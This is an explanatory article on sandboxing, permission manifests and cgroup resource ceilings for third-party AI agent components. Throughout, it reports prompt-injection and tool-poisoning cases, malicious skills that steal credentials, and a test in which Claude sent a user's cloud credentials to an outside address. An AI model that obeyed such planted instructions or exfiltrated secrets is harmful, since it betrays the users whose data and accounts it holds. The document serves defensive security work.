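# Sandboxing, Resource Limits and Anomaly Alerts for Third-Party AI Agent Components

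## What third-party agent components are and what they can do

An AI agent consists of a language model and a host program that runs the model in a loop and carries out the actions the model requests, such as reading a file or sending an email. Most operators get some of the code for these actions from plugins, tool servers and skills published by strangers, and each of these usually brings further software with it. Sandboxing confines such third-party components to a fixed set of files, network connections and operating-system functions. Resource limits cap the memory, processor time, processes and calls a component may use, and alerts notify the operator when a component does something unusual. These measures act on a component while it runs, whereas a review of its code or publisher happens beforehand.

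*Package security problems for AI agents* (2026) lists npm (the main registry for JavaScript packages), PyPI (its Python counterpart), crates.io and the marketplaces of individual agent platforms as sources of these components.

### How an agent uses a component

A language model produces only text, so the host opens files and queries databases for it. Many hosts connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard from the AI company Anthropic. A program that offers tools this way is an MCP server. *Toward Understanding Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) describes how a server's tools reach the model. A user finds a server in a registry and adds it to the host's configuration file. The host collects the names, parameters and descriptions of the tools from all configured servers into one list. It then sends the model this list, along with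 the user's query, the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) and the conversation so far.

Suppose the user wants a summary of last week's bug reports. The model outputs a request that names a tool for listing reports and gives a date. The host sends the request to the server, which runs the tool, and the result goes back to the model as text. The model then requests another call or writes its answer.

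A component's author can affect the user in two ways. The first is through the component's code, which runs on some machine with some set of permissions. The second is through its text, which enters the model's context as a tool description before any call and as a result afterwards. The model may act on that text with whatever other tools it has. Security researchers call text that covertly gives instructions to a model "prompt injection", and use the term "tool poisoning" when the instructions are in a tool's own description.

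### Processes, the kernel and system calls

A process is a running program. The operating system gives each process its own memory, and the system's core, the kernel, controls the disk, the network and the creation of new processes. A process requests access to these through system calls, which the kernel allows or refuses mainly based on the account the process runs under, regardless of who wrote the program. A weather tool that a user starts can therefore, by default, read that user's private keys, browser profile and source code.

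A component uses system calls to open files, make connections and start other processes, whatever language it is written in. This makes system calls a convenient place both to watch a component and to stop it. On Linux, an administrator can use eBPF to load small programs into the kernel, which checks each program before running it. One program might record every new process, and another might refuse connections to a given address.

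### Where the code runs, and with whose permissions

**Local MCP servers.** The host starts a local server on the user's machine by running a command from its configuration, and the server runs with the user's permissions. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector* describes a test of this step by the security company OX Security in GPT Researcher, an agent that let its users specify the command. Any operating-system command the researchers entered ran on the machine, even when no working MCP server started. They traced the behaviour to Anthropic's own MCP code and called it a systemic vulnerability. Anthropic disagreed, saying that a user must approve the change to the configuration. OX Security replied that tens of thousands of developers, most of them not security engineers, could not each be expected to find and guard against the problem. The two companies disagree about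 who is responsible, but neither disputes that whoever controls the command in the configuration can run a process on the machine.

How much a local server can reach depends on the user. Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (2026) describes an administrator's workstation on which MCP servers connected to the firewall and ten other management systems over 1,600 times within seven days. James Lagermann of Corelight, a network-security company, observed the connections.

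**Remote MCP servers.** A remote server runs on its operator's machine. It has no direct access to the user's files or processes, but it receives everything the agent sends it and holds any access to outside accounts that the user has granted. These grants can be broad, and often take the form of an OAuth token, which lets one service act in a user's account on another without the password. *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports Nudge Security's finding that agents on workplace platforms often run on the OAuth grant or key of the employee who set them up. The grant stays valid until someone revokes it, and the logs record the agent's actions under the employee's name.

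The user also has to trust a machine that nobody on their side can inspect. *MCP Servers Connect AI Agents to China, Russia, Home Networks* (OX Security, September 2026) reports that agents can connect through MCP to servers in China and Russia, in private homes and on abandoned domains. Abandoned domains are perhaps the most awkward of these, since a stranger who re-registers the name can answer the agent's calls. A sandbox on the user's machine can only control traffic to a remote server, not confine the server itself.

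A **skill** is a folder of written instructions, scripts and files that an agent loads to gain an ability. The text goes into the model's context. The agent runs the scripts, normally through the same command line it uses for everything else, so the skill has the agent's permissions. Unit 42, the threat-research group of Palo Alto Networks, says that because the skill's logic is not isolated from the agent's authority, installing a malicious skill hands over the agent's identity, including any sessions where it is already logged in.

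Skills are also harder to monitor than tool calls, according to a whitepaper by the vendor Noma Security, summarised in Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* (2026). A defender can log the parameters and response of an MCP call. With a skill, the defender might see it load and later see the agent delete a file, but can only guess whether one led to the other. An operator can still block the deletion without knowing which instruction prompted it, because the deletion goes through a system call.

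**Transitive dependencies.** Most components rely on packages by other authors, which rely on further packages. An operator may never have heard of these transitive dependencies, but their code typically runs inside the component's process. A malicious library has the same access as the program it runs in, according to SecureWorld's *We Spent 15 Years Securing the Supply Chain*.

Pinning a component's version does not pin the packages it depends on. Lagermann found that one MCP server, configured to run a single exact release, had run with 15 different sets of dependencies in five weeks. Of its 69 packages, 23 had changed version, including its cryptography library. The launcher did not use the project's lock file, which lists exact versions with checksums, and fetched packages from PyPI again each time it rebuilt the server's environment.

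### Four sources of misbehaviour

**A component can be malicious from the start.** The best-documented case is ClawHavoc, a campaign on ClawHub, the community marketplace for the OpenClaw agent. *ClawHavoc 341 malicious ClawedBot skills found by the bot they were targeting*, by the security company Koi, reports an audit of all 2,857 skills then on the marketplace. Koi judged 341 of them malicious and attributed 335 to what appeared to be one campaign. The skills posed as tools such as cryptocurrency wallet trackers and YouTube summarisers. The "Prerequisites" section of their professional-looking documentation told users to install a helper program. On Windows, this was a password-protected archive, which antivirus scanners cannot look into. On macOS, it was a command to paste into the terminal that fetched Atomic Stealer, rented malware that collects saved passwords, browser data, SSH keys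 and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet.

The six skills outside the main campaign used other methods. Two contained working code for searching a prediction market, but one line, about 180 lines down, opened a remote shell to the attacker whenever someone ran a search. Another, a supposed weather tool, read the agent's file of secrets and posted it to a public web address.

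A malicious publisher can release a harmless component and add malicious code later. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* describes a campaign, found by the security company Zenity, in which attackers cloned existing skills and later added code that steals credentials. One family of these skills reached 1.7 million downloads, a figure that counts installations rather than people. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* documents that the code searched more than 100 locations for cloud credentials, SSH keys and database passwords. Vercel and GitHub removed the skills after Zenity's report.

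**An honest developer's component can have a compromised dependency.** On 17 November 2026 an attacker published two malicious releases of Microsoft's agent-framework, an agent-building toolkit that is downloaded from PyPI about 190,000 times a month. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework* (2026) gives the details. The attacker hid a credential stealer in a type of file that Python processes every time it starts, so the code ran even if no program used the framework. It copied credential files and read environment variables, which often hold secrets, from up to 300 other processes. The framework kept working as usual. After PyPI quarantined the first release, the attacker uploaded the second. The earlier compromise of LiteLLM, a library for calling language models, also reached agents through a package their developers trusted.

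**Malicious text can steer a component that contains no malicious code, or the agent that uses it.** In ContextCrush, one of Noma's examples, a developer asks a coding agent for help, and the agent fetches documentation from a library entry that an attacker has poisoned. Hidden instructions in the documentation direct the agent to read local files and paste them into a GitHub issue that the attacker controls. In another attack, DockerDash, the instructions are in a software image's metadata, and Docker's assistant runs the attacker's commands after inspecting the image. In both cases, the programs do what their publishers built them to do, so a code review would find no malware. The conditions for such attacks are common. Noma found that half of the MCP servers able to communicate externally also take in untrusted text and have access to sensitive data.

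**A component can simply be faulty.** Aikido's *Agent skills spreading hallucinated npx commands* describes skills that told agents to download and run react-codeshift, a package that did not exist. A language model had apparently made up the name, and nobody had checked. Anyone could have registered the name and had agents run their code. Old components are a more ordinary problem. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* that coding agents install MCP servers they know from training data but that maintainers have since abandoned, leaving serious flaws unfixed.

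Snyk's *ToxicSkills malicious AI agent skills ClawHub* found at least one security flaw in 1,467 of 3,984 skills, or 37%. These flaws include careless handling of passwords as well as malware. Snyk confirmed 76 of the skills, about 2%, as malicious.

### How common malicious components are

Estimates of the share of skills that are malicious vary considerably. The 341 malicious skills Koi found made up 12% of ClawHub at the time. By 16 February 2026 Koi had counted 824, but the marketplace had grown to more than 10,700 skills, so the share had fallen below 8%. Unit 42 cites a Bitdefender analysis that found around 17% in OpenClaw's first weeks. The companies examined different collections at different times and used different tests of malice, and all of them sell security products. Their counts support little more than a range of 2% to 17% for the share of malicious skills on offer, and they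 don't measure how often people installed them.

The largest count comes from OX Security's *Plug and Pray* report, for which the company analysed 542,207 components from npm, PyPI, MCP servers and agent skills between July and October 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path*. Of the MCP servers that OX Security flagged as suspicious, 22% contained prompt injection or tool poisoning, and 16% contained code that runs at installation or import. The magazine does not give the number of flagged servers, so these percentages cannot be used to calculate a rate for MCP servers in general.

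The percentages do show how the attacks divide. Among skills, the corresponding figures were 26% and 0%, and 44% contained instructions telling the agent to send data out. These shares, too, seem to describe only suspicious skills. The 0% is plausible because a skill is mostly text that an agent reads. With that figure at zero, a scanner looking for hostile installation scripts would have missed every one of the suspicious skills.

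### Why review before installation is not enough

Publishing a malicious component is easy. OX Security reports in *The MCP Supply Chain Risk Insights for Security Leaders* that it submitted a malicious test server to 11 MCP marketplaces and nine accepted it without review. SecureWorld claims that the agent ecosystem has none of the protections that npm built over 15 years, such as mandatory two-factor authentication for popular packages. That claim is too strong for components distributed through npm itself, but it fits skill marketplaces better.

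Stricter marketplaces would help with crude cases but would not solve the problem, because a review examines one version at one moment and scanners miss some threats that are already present. Zenity's cloned skills turned malicious after publication. Corelight's server kept the same version number through all 15 sets of dependencies. Of the MCP servers in OX Security's analysis, 67% ran on publisher-controlled infrastructure, where outsiders could not check which code was running. Comparing versions would not have caught most of the rest either, since 82% were malicious in the first version OX Security saw.

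Some of this drift is preventable. Corelight froze five servers by installing each once from a lock file with checksums and turning off update checks. Over two weeks and 457 starts, the installed packages never changed. But frozen packages become outdated. In one server, 40 packages were already older than the versions the launcher would have fetched that day, and some of those were security-sensitive. Freezing also doesn't protect against a poisoned document that the agent reads later.

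An operator therefore has to assume that some bad component will get through, and decide in advance what it will be able to access. Box's *AI agents are creating new supply chain crisis* recommends granting permissions separately for each connection, so that a component doesn't inherit all the agent's permissions. It also recommends running agents in containers with controlled network traffic, even when the skills they use have been vetted. Eric Paulsen of the software company Coder gave similar advice after the attack on Microsoft's package. He said a compromised package would have "very little to steal and nowhere to send it" if operators deleted build environments after each job, let credentials expire within an hour, and blocked outbound connections to unapproved destinations.

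## Isolating a component from the host machine and the agent

An operator who expects some bad component to get through needs limits that hold whatever the component does. Isolation means that the kernel, or another program the component cannot influence, blocks access to a file, a connection or a system call. A safeguard meets this definition if it would hold even if an attacker had written every line of the component. Many programs read an environment variable that routes their web traffic through a filtering proxy. A hostile program can ignore the variable and connect directly, so isolation requires a safeguard such as a kernel rule that blocks direct connections.

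### Why prompts and instructions are not isolation

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, launched with permission prompts as its main defence. It could read files freely but had to ask before it wrote a file, ran a command or used the network. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users approved about 93% of these prompts and paid less attention to each one as they saw more of them, an effect usually called approval fatigue. Most of what a coding agent asks to do is harmless and should be approved, so the 93% alone doesn't prove that users were careless. The share of harmful requests that users approved would be better evidence, but Anthropic does not give it.

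Experienced users let actions through automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupted the agent more often. They seem to have switched from checking each step to intervening when the agent goes off course, which works only if they notice that it has.

Prompts also miss some of what third-party components do. A prompt covers something the agent asks to do, such as starting a server or calling a tool, but once a local server is running, it opens files through system calls, which raise no prompt. Code can also run before the first prompt appears. Anthropic received three reports of this between mid-2025 and January 2026. In the most direct case, a developer opened a stranger's repository, and Claude Code ran a command from the repository's settings before asking whether the developer trusted the folder.

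A second model can take over the approvals, as in Claude Code's "auto mode". It blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and misses about 17% of the actions in which the agent oversteps its task. Anthropic recommends it as an extra layer inside a sandbox rather than a replacement for one.

Written instructions and training affect what a model tends to do, and they can work well. On one benchmark of prompt injection, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, and 5–6% of the time when attackers had 100 attempts and could adapt. But in an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher persuaded an Anthropic employee to paste in a prompt that looked like a routine task. One step was to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Because the request came from the user, there was nothing unusual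 for the model's defences to detect.

Instructions to the model also don't control a component's own code. The fake weather skill on ClawHub posted the agent's secrets from a script, and the system prompt could not have stopped that script once it was running.

Isolation can make many permission prompts unnecessary. When Anthropic added an operating-system sandbox to Claude Code that limited writing to the project folder and blocked network access by default, permission prompts fell by 84%.

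### A scale for the strength of a sandbox

Developers use "sandbox" for anything from a read-only folder to a separate virtual machine. In March 2026 a developer writing as georgebuilds proposed a common scale in *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*. It rates a product's strength from 0 to 4 on each of seven layers: separation from the host, resource limits, files, network, credentials, control over particular actions, and logging.

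| Score | Name | What enforces the limit | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Nothing | A server started as an ordinary program |
| 1 | Cooperative | The component's own good behaviour | A proxy setting in an environment variable |
| 2 | Software-enforced | A separate program, whose rules the operator can change during the session | An ordinary container |
| 3 | Kernel-enforced | The kernel, under rules that nobody can loosen during the session | A system-call filter |
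| 4 | Structural | The absence of the resource from the sandbox | A sandbox with no network device |

The full text of *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)* also caps the score at 1 if there is an escape hatch, meaning any way to run something outside the restrictions. Human approval gets no score because the person, rather than the sandbox, does the enforcing.

The scale is more useful as a vocabulary than as a measurement. Its author marks it as version 1.0, pending community review. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion piece by Coder's chief executive, points out that nearly all of its product scores rest on documentation rather than hands-on tests. The project provides a program operators can run inside a sandbox to check the claims.

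### What each mechanism separates

The lightest sandboxes use features built into the operating system. On Linux the basic one is the namespace, which gives a group of processes its own view of part of the system. A component with its own filesystem namespace can open only the folders the operator has put there, and one with its own network namespace may have no route to the outside. A container, such as one made with Docker, is a group of processes with their own namespaces. Bubblewrap, a small Linux tool, confines a single command in a similar way and needs no administrator rights.

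A process in a namespace still sends its system calls to the host's kernel. Operators therefore add a system-call filter, known on Linux as seccomp, to block calls the component shouldn't need. Docker's default filter blocks about 44 system calls. On macOS, the comparable framework is Seatbelt, through which the kernel checks each process against a profile of permitted files and connections. The taxonomy gives namespaces a 2 on their own and a 3 when combined with a seccomp filter or similar kernel rule. Seatbelt also gets a 3.

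All of these sandboxes share the kernel with the host, so a component that exploits a kernel bug can break out. A more ordinary risk is that the operator puts files in the sandbox that the component shouldn't see. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* describes a hardened container that runs as an ordinary user, with no administrative powers, no external network and only a read-only copy of the project. Anthropic warns that even this container can expose secrets, because project folders often contain passwords, cloud keys and access tokens, which a component can read without breaking out.

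gVisor puts an extra program between the component and the kernel. When the component asks to open a file, gVisor intercepts the system call and handles it in its own code, which imitates the Linux kernel. Most calls never reach the real one. An attacker would first have to exploit gVisor, and would then have only limited access to the kernel beneath it. Anthropic uses gVisor on its own servers for code that Claude runs in the claude.ai chat service.

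How much isolation slows a component depends on what the component does. Pure calculation runs at about normal speed. Simple system calls take about twice as long, and work that opens and closes many files can be 10 to 200 times slower. The slowdown hardly matters for a tool that makes one web request per call, but it could make a tool that searches a large code repository unusable.

A virtual machine isolates the component further by giving it its own kernel. A program called a hypervisor uses the processor's virtualization features to separate this guest kernel from the host. A component that takes over the guest kernel would still need a flaw in the hypervisor, or in the code that imitates disks and other devices, to escape the virtual machine. The guest and the host still share the physical hardware and any folder that the operator mounts in both. Firecracker, a hypervisor designed for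 small virtual machines (microVMs), leaves out most of the imitated devices and can start a machine in under 125 milliseconds with less than 5 MiB of extra memory. Such machines are rated 4 in the taxonomy.

WebAssembly is a portable instruction format that runs inside a host program called a runtime. Code in this format has no system calls of its own and can only call functions that the runtime provides. The WebAssembly System Interface (WASI) is a standard set of these functions. *MCP-SandboxScan* (Tan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) uses WebAssembly in an auditing tool for MCP servers. The tool's runtime gives a component selected environment variables and one chosen folder, and it refuses or mediates network access by default.

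Few existing components can run this way, because a developer must first compile the tool to WebAssembly or write an adapter for it. Tan and colleagues run unmodified servers as ordinary processes and recommend putting a second sandbox, such as Docker or bubblewrap, around these processes.

WebAssembly also has no fixed place on the scale. The taxonomy doesn't list it by name, and the nearest entry, for language interpreters, ranges from 0 to 4 depending on how secure the interpreter is. A memory bug in the WebAssembly runtime can expose the host program that contains it, whereas an attacker who compromises a virtual machine's guest kernel still has to get past the hypervisor.

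### Reading the scores

The scale is too coarse to use for choosing a mechanism. A container with a system-call filter and a gVisor sandbox both score 3, although only gVisor keeps most system calls away from the host's kernel. Anthropic's own guide rates gVisor "excellent" if set up correctly, and says a container's strength depends on its setup. It also says virtual machines aren't automatically safer than gVisor, despite their higher score, because their security depends heavily on the quality of the hypervisor. Two virtual machines can both score 4 even if one goes months without a security update. *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026), a comparison of five products, includes each product's record of vulnerabilities and speed of patching, and attributes differences within a class to the individual products.

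A high score on one layer also doesn't imply a high score on the others. E2B, a cloud service that runs agents' code in Firecracker machines, scores 4 for separation from the host but 1 for credentials, because secrets sit in environment variables that the agent can read. The taxonomy counts data theft as addressed only if files, network and credentials each score at least 2. By that rule, the author says, the most common arrangement, a strong virtual machine with an open network and raw credentials inside, gives a false sense of security. A component in such a machine can still send out everything the operator gave it to work with, even though it can't touch the user's laptop.

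Most components need some files and some network access, so the useful question is which ones.

### Permissions for one component at a time

*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) describes a permission scheme for MCP servers modelled on Android, where each app declares the permissions it needs. Each server comes with a manifest, a short file that describes its purpose and lists its capabilities from a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary covers files, environment variables, commands and processes, the network, devices such as cameras, and a few other resources such as the clipboard.

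The manifest can declare that a server reads files, but not which files on a particular user's machine. When the server starts, the user approves concrete permissions under each heading in the manifest, such as one folder or one web address. The enforcement program, AgentBox, then runs the server in a Docker container that contains only the approved folders and variables from the user's machine. If the agent requests a permission under a heading that the manifest doesn't list, AgentBox stops. The server needs no changes.

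Suppose a tool only resizes images. Its manifest could look like this. The capability names are AgentBound's, and the two field names are simply for illustration:

```json
{
  "description": "Resizes images from one folder and saves the results in another.",
  "capabilities": [
    "mcp.ac.filesystem.read",
    "mcp.ac.filesystem.write"
  ]
}
```

At startup the user grants read-only access to a folder of originals and read-write access to a separate folder for the results. If a later version of the tool is malicious, it can't read the user's SSH keys or the cloud password in the user's environment, because the container includes neither. The container's firewall also blocks it from sending the photographs to a stranger's server, because the manifest lists no network capability.

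Keeping the originals in a separate, read-only folder means that the only user files the tool can damage are the resized copies. AgentBound lists writing and deleting as different capabilities, but Bühler and colleagues note that an enforcement program may treat them as one. Even if it doesn't, a program that can overwrite a picture can destroy it. If the tool hands the work to a separate command-line program, it also needs `mcp.ac.system.exec`, the capability to run commands. The second program would run in the same container, under the same limits.

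The resizer could still fill the disk by writing to the results folder, so it needs a resource ceiling. It also returns text to the agent, and the manifest has no entry for what that text may contain. A hostile version could report that the image is ready and add an instruction to fetch some other file, and the agent may have far wider permissions than the resizer.

#### How accurate the manifests are

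Thousands of MCP servers have no manifest, so Bühler and colleagues used language models to write manifests for some of them. They took the 300 servers with the most GitHub stars from a public directory and could download 296. For each server, a smaller model read the code and documentation and drafted five manifests, and a larger model merged them. The total cost was $99.25, including a second run with Android's list of permissions for comparison.

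Of the 296 manifests, 83.1% included outgoing network access, 79.6% environment variables, 74.1% reading files and 49.3% writing them. At least 57% of the servers therefore both read files and use the network, which is enough to steal data. For these servers, the general manifest rules out little, and almost all the protection comes from the second step, where someone names the specific folder and address.

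The paper's headline figure is that 80.9% of the manifests were correct, but this comes from a much smaller group than the 296. The researchers sent manifests to the developers of 96 servers, and 74% didn't reply. About 17 developers accepted the manifest, four rejected it, and four were still discussing it. The 80.9% is the 17 who accepted out of the 21 who made a decision. With so few replies, the true rate among developers like these could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 92%, and those who answered may not be typical.

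In a separate check, two authors wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers and compared them with the generated ones. The two versions agreed on 787 of 816 capabilities (96.4%). That figure makes the method look slightly better than it is, because almost no server needs a camera or Bluetooth and any generator would get those right. The survey of developers counted whole manifests, and by that measure 28 of the 48 (58%) matched exactly.

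Most of the mistakes were the safer kind. In 23 of the 29 disagreements, the generated manifest left out a capability that the authors had included, which breaks the tool, so somebody notices. In the other six, it included an unneeded capability, which gives the component extra access. Generated manifests are good first drafts, but someone who knows the tool still needs to review them.

When a model generates a manifest from a malicious component's source code, it may list the hostile behaviour as a requirement, because the manifest describes what the code does. Bühler and colleagues avoided this in part of their security test by using manifests generated from the harmless original versions of the servers, but an operator who encounters a server for the first time has no such version.

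#### Attacks blocked and missed

The researchers first wrote a server designed to steal an SSH key. Without a sandbox, it read the key and sent it out. With the network blocked, it could read the key but not send it. In the full sandbox, it couldn't even read the key.

In a test on 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections, AgentBox stopped eight, failed to stop five, and stopped only some of the attacks in the last, which combined several. It stopped a Google Maps server that assembled the attacker's address from character codes so that the address never appeared as readable text in the program. AgentBox did not need to recognise the trick, because the permissions allowed connections only to Google's address. It also stopped a server that worked normally for its first calls and then changed its tool description to tell the agent to fetch secret keys from a configuration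 file.

The attacks that AgentBox missed all used access that its rules allowed. In one, the description of a server that tells the time contained an instruction for the model to redirect cryptocurrency transfers to the attacker's account whenever it used a wallet tool. The wallet tool belonged to another server, which had permission to make transfers, so no component broke a rule. In another, a flaw in a WeChat server let an attacker insert commands into its database queries. The server needed database access to work, and AgentBox couldn't distinguish malicious queries from legitimate ones.

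Bühler and colleagues conclude that AgentBox prevents all attacks that target system resources and exceed the permissions, but this is nearly true by definition. It is more informative that more than a third of these 14 servers carried an attack that needed no forbidden access. The collections are too small, and too far from a random sample, to show how common such attacks are in practice.

AgentBox's container slows a server only slightly. It added less than half a second to startup and under a millisecond to an average operation afterwards. The overhead is this low because AgentBox uses ordinary Docker, which shares the host's kernel, so a flaw in Docker or the kernel would defeat the isolation.

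Two weaknesses seem more practical. First, AgentBox downloads and installs the server's package inside the container before it closes the network, so an installation script could send out any folder or secret already there. Installing the package first, in a container with nothing sensitive in it, would close this gap. Second, someone has to approve the concrete permissions, and folders that change need approval on every run, which brings prompts back. At least these prompts come at the start and set a boundary, so one careful answer covers everything the server does until it stops.

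### Where to draw the boundary

Even a strong sandbox restricts only the components that run inside it. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers the agent's shell commands and the processes they start. It doesn't cover local MCP servers, which run with the user's full access, or the automatic commands called hooks. It is also off by default. A user who turns it on and sees it block commands could reasonably but wrongly assume that it also covers the servers.

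The same sandbox lets the agent retry a failed command outside it. Depending on the settings, the user, a classifier, or nobody has to approve the retry. Under the taxonomy's rule, the default arrangement can rate no higher than 1 because of this, however good the kernel's enforcement is. A strict setting turns the retry off.

An operator can also sandbox the whole agent. Anthropic says its open-source sandbox runtime, which uses bubblewrap on Linux and Seatbelt on macOS, can wrap the entire Claude Code process, including its MCP servers and hooks. This protects the rest of the machine, but it doesn't protect the agent from its components or the components from one another, because they all run in the same sandbox. A malicious server may be able to read the project, the agent's settings and other components' credentials.

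AgentBound closes that gap by putting a boundary around each component. Anthropic says that the runtime can sandbox individual MCP servers as well as whole agents. Isolating each component separately takes more work, because someone has to decide on permissions for every server. It also works poorly for tools that need to cooperate through shared files or processes.

Anthropic ran into these difficulties with Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for general office work. Its users can't be expected to judge shell commands, so the first version ran inside a full virtual machine. The virtual machine contained the user's chosen workspace folder and a folder of Claude's settings, while the user's credentials stayed outside in the host's keychain. The program that runs the model was also inside the virtual machine, so no part of the agent outside it could grant an exception.

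Anthropic later moved that program out because users could do nothing when the virtual machine failed to start. It considers the effect on security minimal, since the agent's commands still run inside the virtual machine. Anthropic gives three reasons for also moving the local MCP servers out: they were harder to audit inside the virtual machine, updates to it broke the software they depended on, and servers that work with other programs on the computer, such as a local database, had to run outside anyway. Anthropic now treats local servers like any other software a user chooses to install, and lets administrators decide which ones to permit.

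Moving the server out of the virtual machine removes considerable protection. A malicious server inside it could have damaged the workspace and read its contents, but one outside runs with the user's permissions and can also look for SSH keys, browser data and every other document. The virtual machine still guards against commands from a misled agent, but the user must again trust the publisher of any third-party server.

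Anthropic's reasons are valid, but not all of them justify leaving servers unconfined. A server that has to talk to a local database can't easily run in a sealed machine. But most of the popular servers in AgentBound's survey needed some mix of files, environment variables and network access, and a container can grant each of these separately. Broken dependencies are a reason to give each server its own environment, isolated from the machine's updates. An operator who uses Cowork can therefore recover much of the lost protection by starting local servers through a container or the sandbox runtime and leaving only the exceptions unconfined.

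### Local or remote servers

The other way to keep a server's code off the user's machine is to run it on a machine that someone else operates. The research company FutureSearch switched to this after the LiteLLM compromise. Its account, *How a Poisoned litellm Package Compromised an MCP Server in Cursor*, describes how an employee's code editor, Cursor, automatically started one of the company's own MCP servers. The launcher fetched the server's dependencies and, because the LiteLLM version wasn't pinned, downloaded a release that attackers had uploaded minutes earlier. The malicious code ran immediately, without any prompt injection or decision by a model.

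FutureSearch argues that a remote server prevents this kind of attack. If no code runs locally, a poisoned dependency can't access the user's files, and the company has only one audited version to maintain. FutureSearch concedes that local servers also have advantages and that a remote server isn't always possible.

Anthropic emphasises the risk from remote tools, whose operators can change their behaviour at any time after the user has approved them. With a local tool, the user can read the code and pin the version. Anthropic continually reviews the servers in its own directory. It advises treating all others as untrusted and trying them first with fake data, in an environment where a malicious tool could do little damage.

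Anthropic and FutureSearch are both right about the danger they describe, but both overstate the safety of the alternative. Anthropic's claim that a local tool won't change without the user's knowledge holds only if the user has also frozen its dependencies. FutureSearch's local server changed overnight, and Corelight's drifted for weeks. FutureSearch's single audited version gives assurance mainly to FutureSearch, since its users can't check it. A poisoned dependency on the shared server could no longer reach users' laptops, but it could reach every user's data and access tokens at once.

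The choice between a remote and a local server depends on where the data already is. For a tool that works with GitHub issues, a remote server run by GitHub adds little risk because GitHub already holds the issues. For the image resizer, a remote server would mean sending private photographs to a stranger for a job a laptop can do in a second. A local server with frozen dependencies, access to only two folders and no network access is safer, and this setup would have stopped the poisoned LiteLLM release from reaching anything else on the machine.

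## Ceilings on memory, processor time, processes and calls

An image resizer that can reach only two folders can still use up the machine's memory, run forever or start thousands of copies of itself. Preventing this requires a resource ceiling, an enforced maximum on what a component may consume. As with isolation, the component must not be able to override the ceiling, so a memory setting in the component's own configuration file doesn't qualify.

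Operators set ceilings to protect other work, so that a tool with a memory leak doesn't crash the user's editor or another customer's agent. They also set them to limit what a misbehaving component can do, such as how much cryptocurrency it can mine or how much of the user's money it can spend on model calls. A ceiling that protects other work can be generous when the machine has capacity to spare, but one that limits misbehavior has to stay close to what the component's job needs, even when nothing else is running.

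Ceilings do almost nothing against theft, because stealing takes few resources. *AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that coding agents' commands for looking through files added 4.5 MB of memory on average, while the heaviest 5% of test runs added 518 MB or more with one of the models. The fake weather skill on ClawHub only had to read one small file and make one web request. A ceiling low enough to stop that would also stop most legitimate tools from starting.

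### What a process experiences at each limit

Linux enforces most ceilings through control groups, or cgroups. A cgroup is a set of processes whose resource use the kernel counts and limits together. A new process starts in its parent's cgroup, so a component can't get around a limit by starting more processes. Cgroups form a tree, and a limit on one group covers everything below it. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Control Group v2*, the limit still applies if the operator lets a component manage its own subgroups.

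The operator sets each control by writing a value to a file. Memory, processor time and the number of processes are unlimited by default, so a container with strict rules for files and network access can still have no ceiling on these three resources.

| File | What it controls | What the component experiences |
|---|---|---|
| `memory.high` | Memory, as a soft limit | It slows down while the kernel tries to take memory back |
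| `memory.max` | Memory, as a hard limit | If the kernel can't free enough memory, it kills a process in the group |
| `cpu.max` | Processor time per period | It pauses until the next period, without an error |
| `pids.max` | Number of processes and threads | It gets an error when it tries to start another one |
| `cgroup.freeze` | Whether the group runs at all | It stops, and continues when the operator unfreezes it |
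| `cgroup.kill` | Immediate end of the group | It ends without a chance to save or clean up |

Going over `memory.high` never makes the kernel kill anything, and in extreme conditions usage can climb past the limit. The Linux kernel documentation recommends `memory.high` where another program watches the group and decides whether to grant more memory or end the job. Without such a program, a component that uses too much memory can run very slowly indefinitely. Setting `memory.max` somewhat higher makes sense as a backstop. If the machine has swap space, the kernel may also move some of the component's memory to disk, and `memory.swap.max` limits how much.

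When a component reaches its hard memory limit, the kernel may kill one of its processes and leave the others running. A server that loses a helper process this way might hang or return an incomplete result. Setting `memory.oom.group` to 1 makes the kernel kill the whole group instead.

`cpu.max` takes two numbers in microseconds. The setting `50000 100000` allows 50 milliseconds of processor time in every 100, or half of one core, and `200000 100000` allows two full cores. This caps the rate but not the total, so a cryptocurrency miner held to half a core can still run for weeks. A related file, `cpu.weight`, only divides the processor among groups that want it at the same time, so it protects other work well but doesn't limit a miner on an otherwise idle machine.

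`pids.max` counts threads as well as processes, so a single-process server that starts many threads needs a limit high enough to cover them. The limit stops a fork bomb, a program that keeps copying itself and can use up the machine's process IDs before memory runs out. Lowering the limit blocks new processes but doesn't end existing ones.

An operator who suspects a component can freeze it before killing it. Frozen processes stay in memory, where an investigator can examine them, but they keep the memory they hold. Killing the group with `cgroup.kill` frees that memory. This is more reliable than using a script that lists the processes and ends them one by one, because the kernel also kills any processes the component starts in the meantime, which a script can miss.

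None of these files limits disk space. `io.max` limits how fast a group reads and writes, so at best it delays the moment when the disk is full. For the image resizer, the operator could put the results folder on a volume of fixed size. The rest of its ceilings might look like this:

```
memory.high        400M
memory.max         600M
memory.oom.group   1
cpu.max            100000 100000
pids.max           32
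```

The values are illustrative. To choose real ones, the operator would run the tool on the largest photographs it must handle, then read `memory.peak` and `pids.peak`, where the kernel records the highest use so far.

### Limits on running time

A process that sleeps or waits for a network reply uses hardly any processor time, so `cpu.max` can't end it. Ending it requires a limit on real (wall-clock) time. The host starts a timer when a call begins and ends the call when the timer runs out. Killing the call's whole cgroup at that point also stops any process the tool left running in the background.

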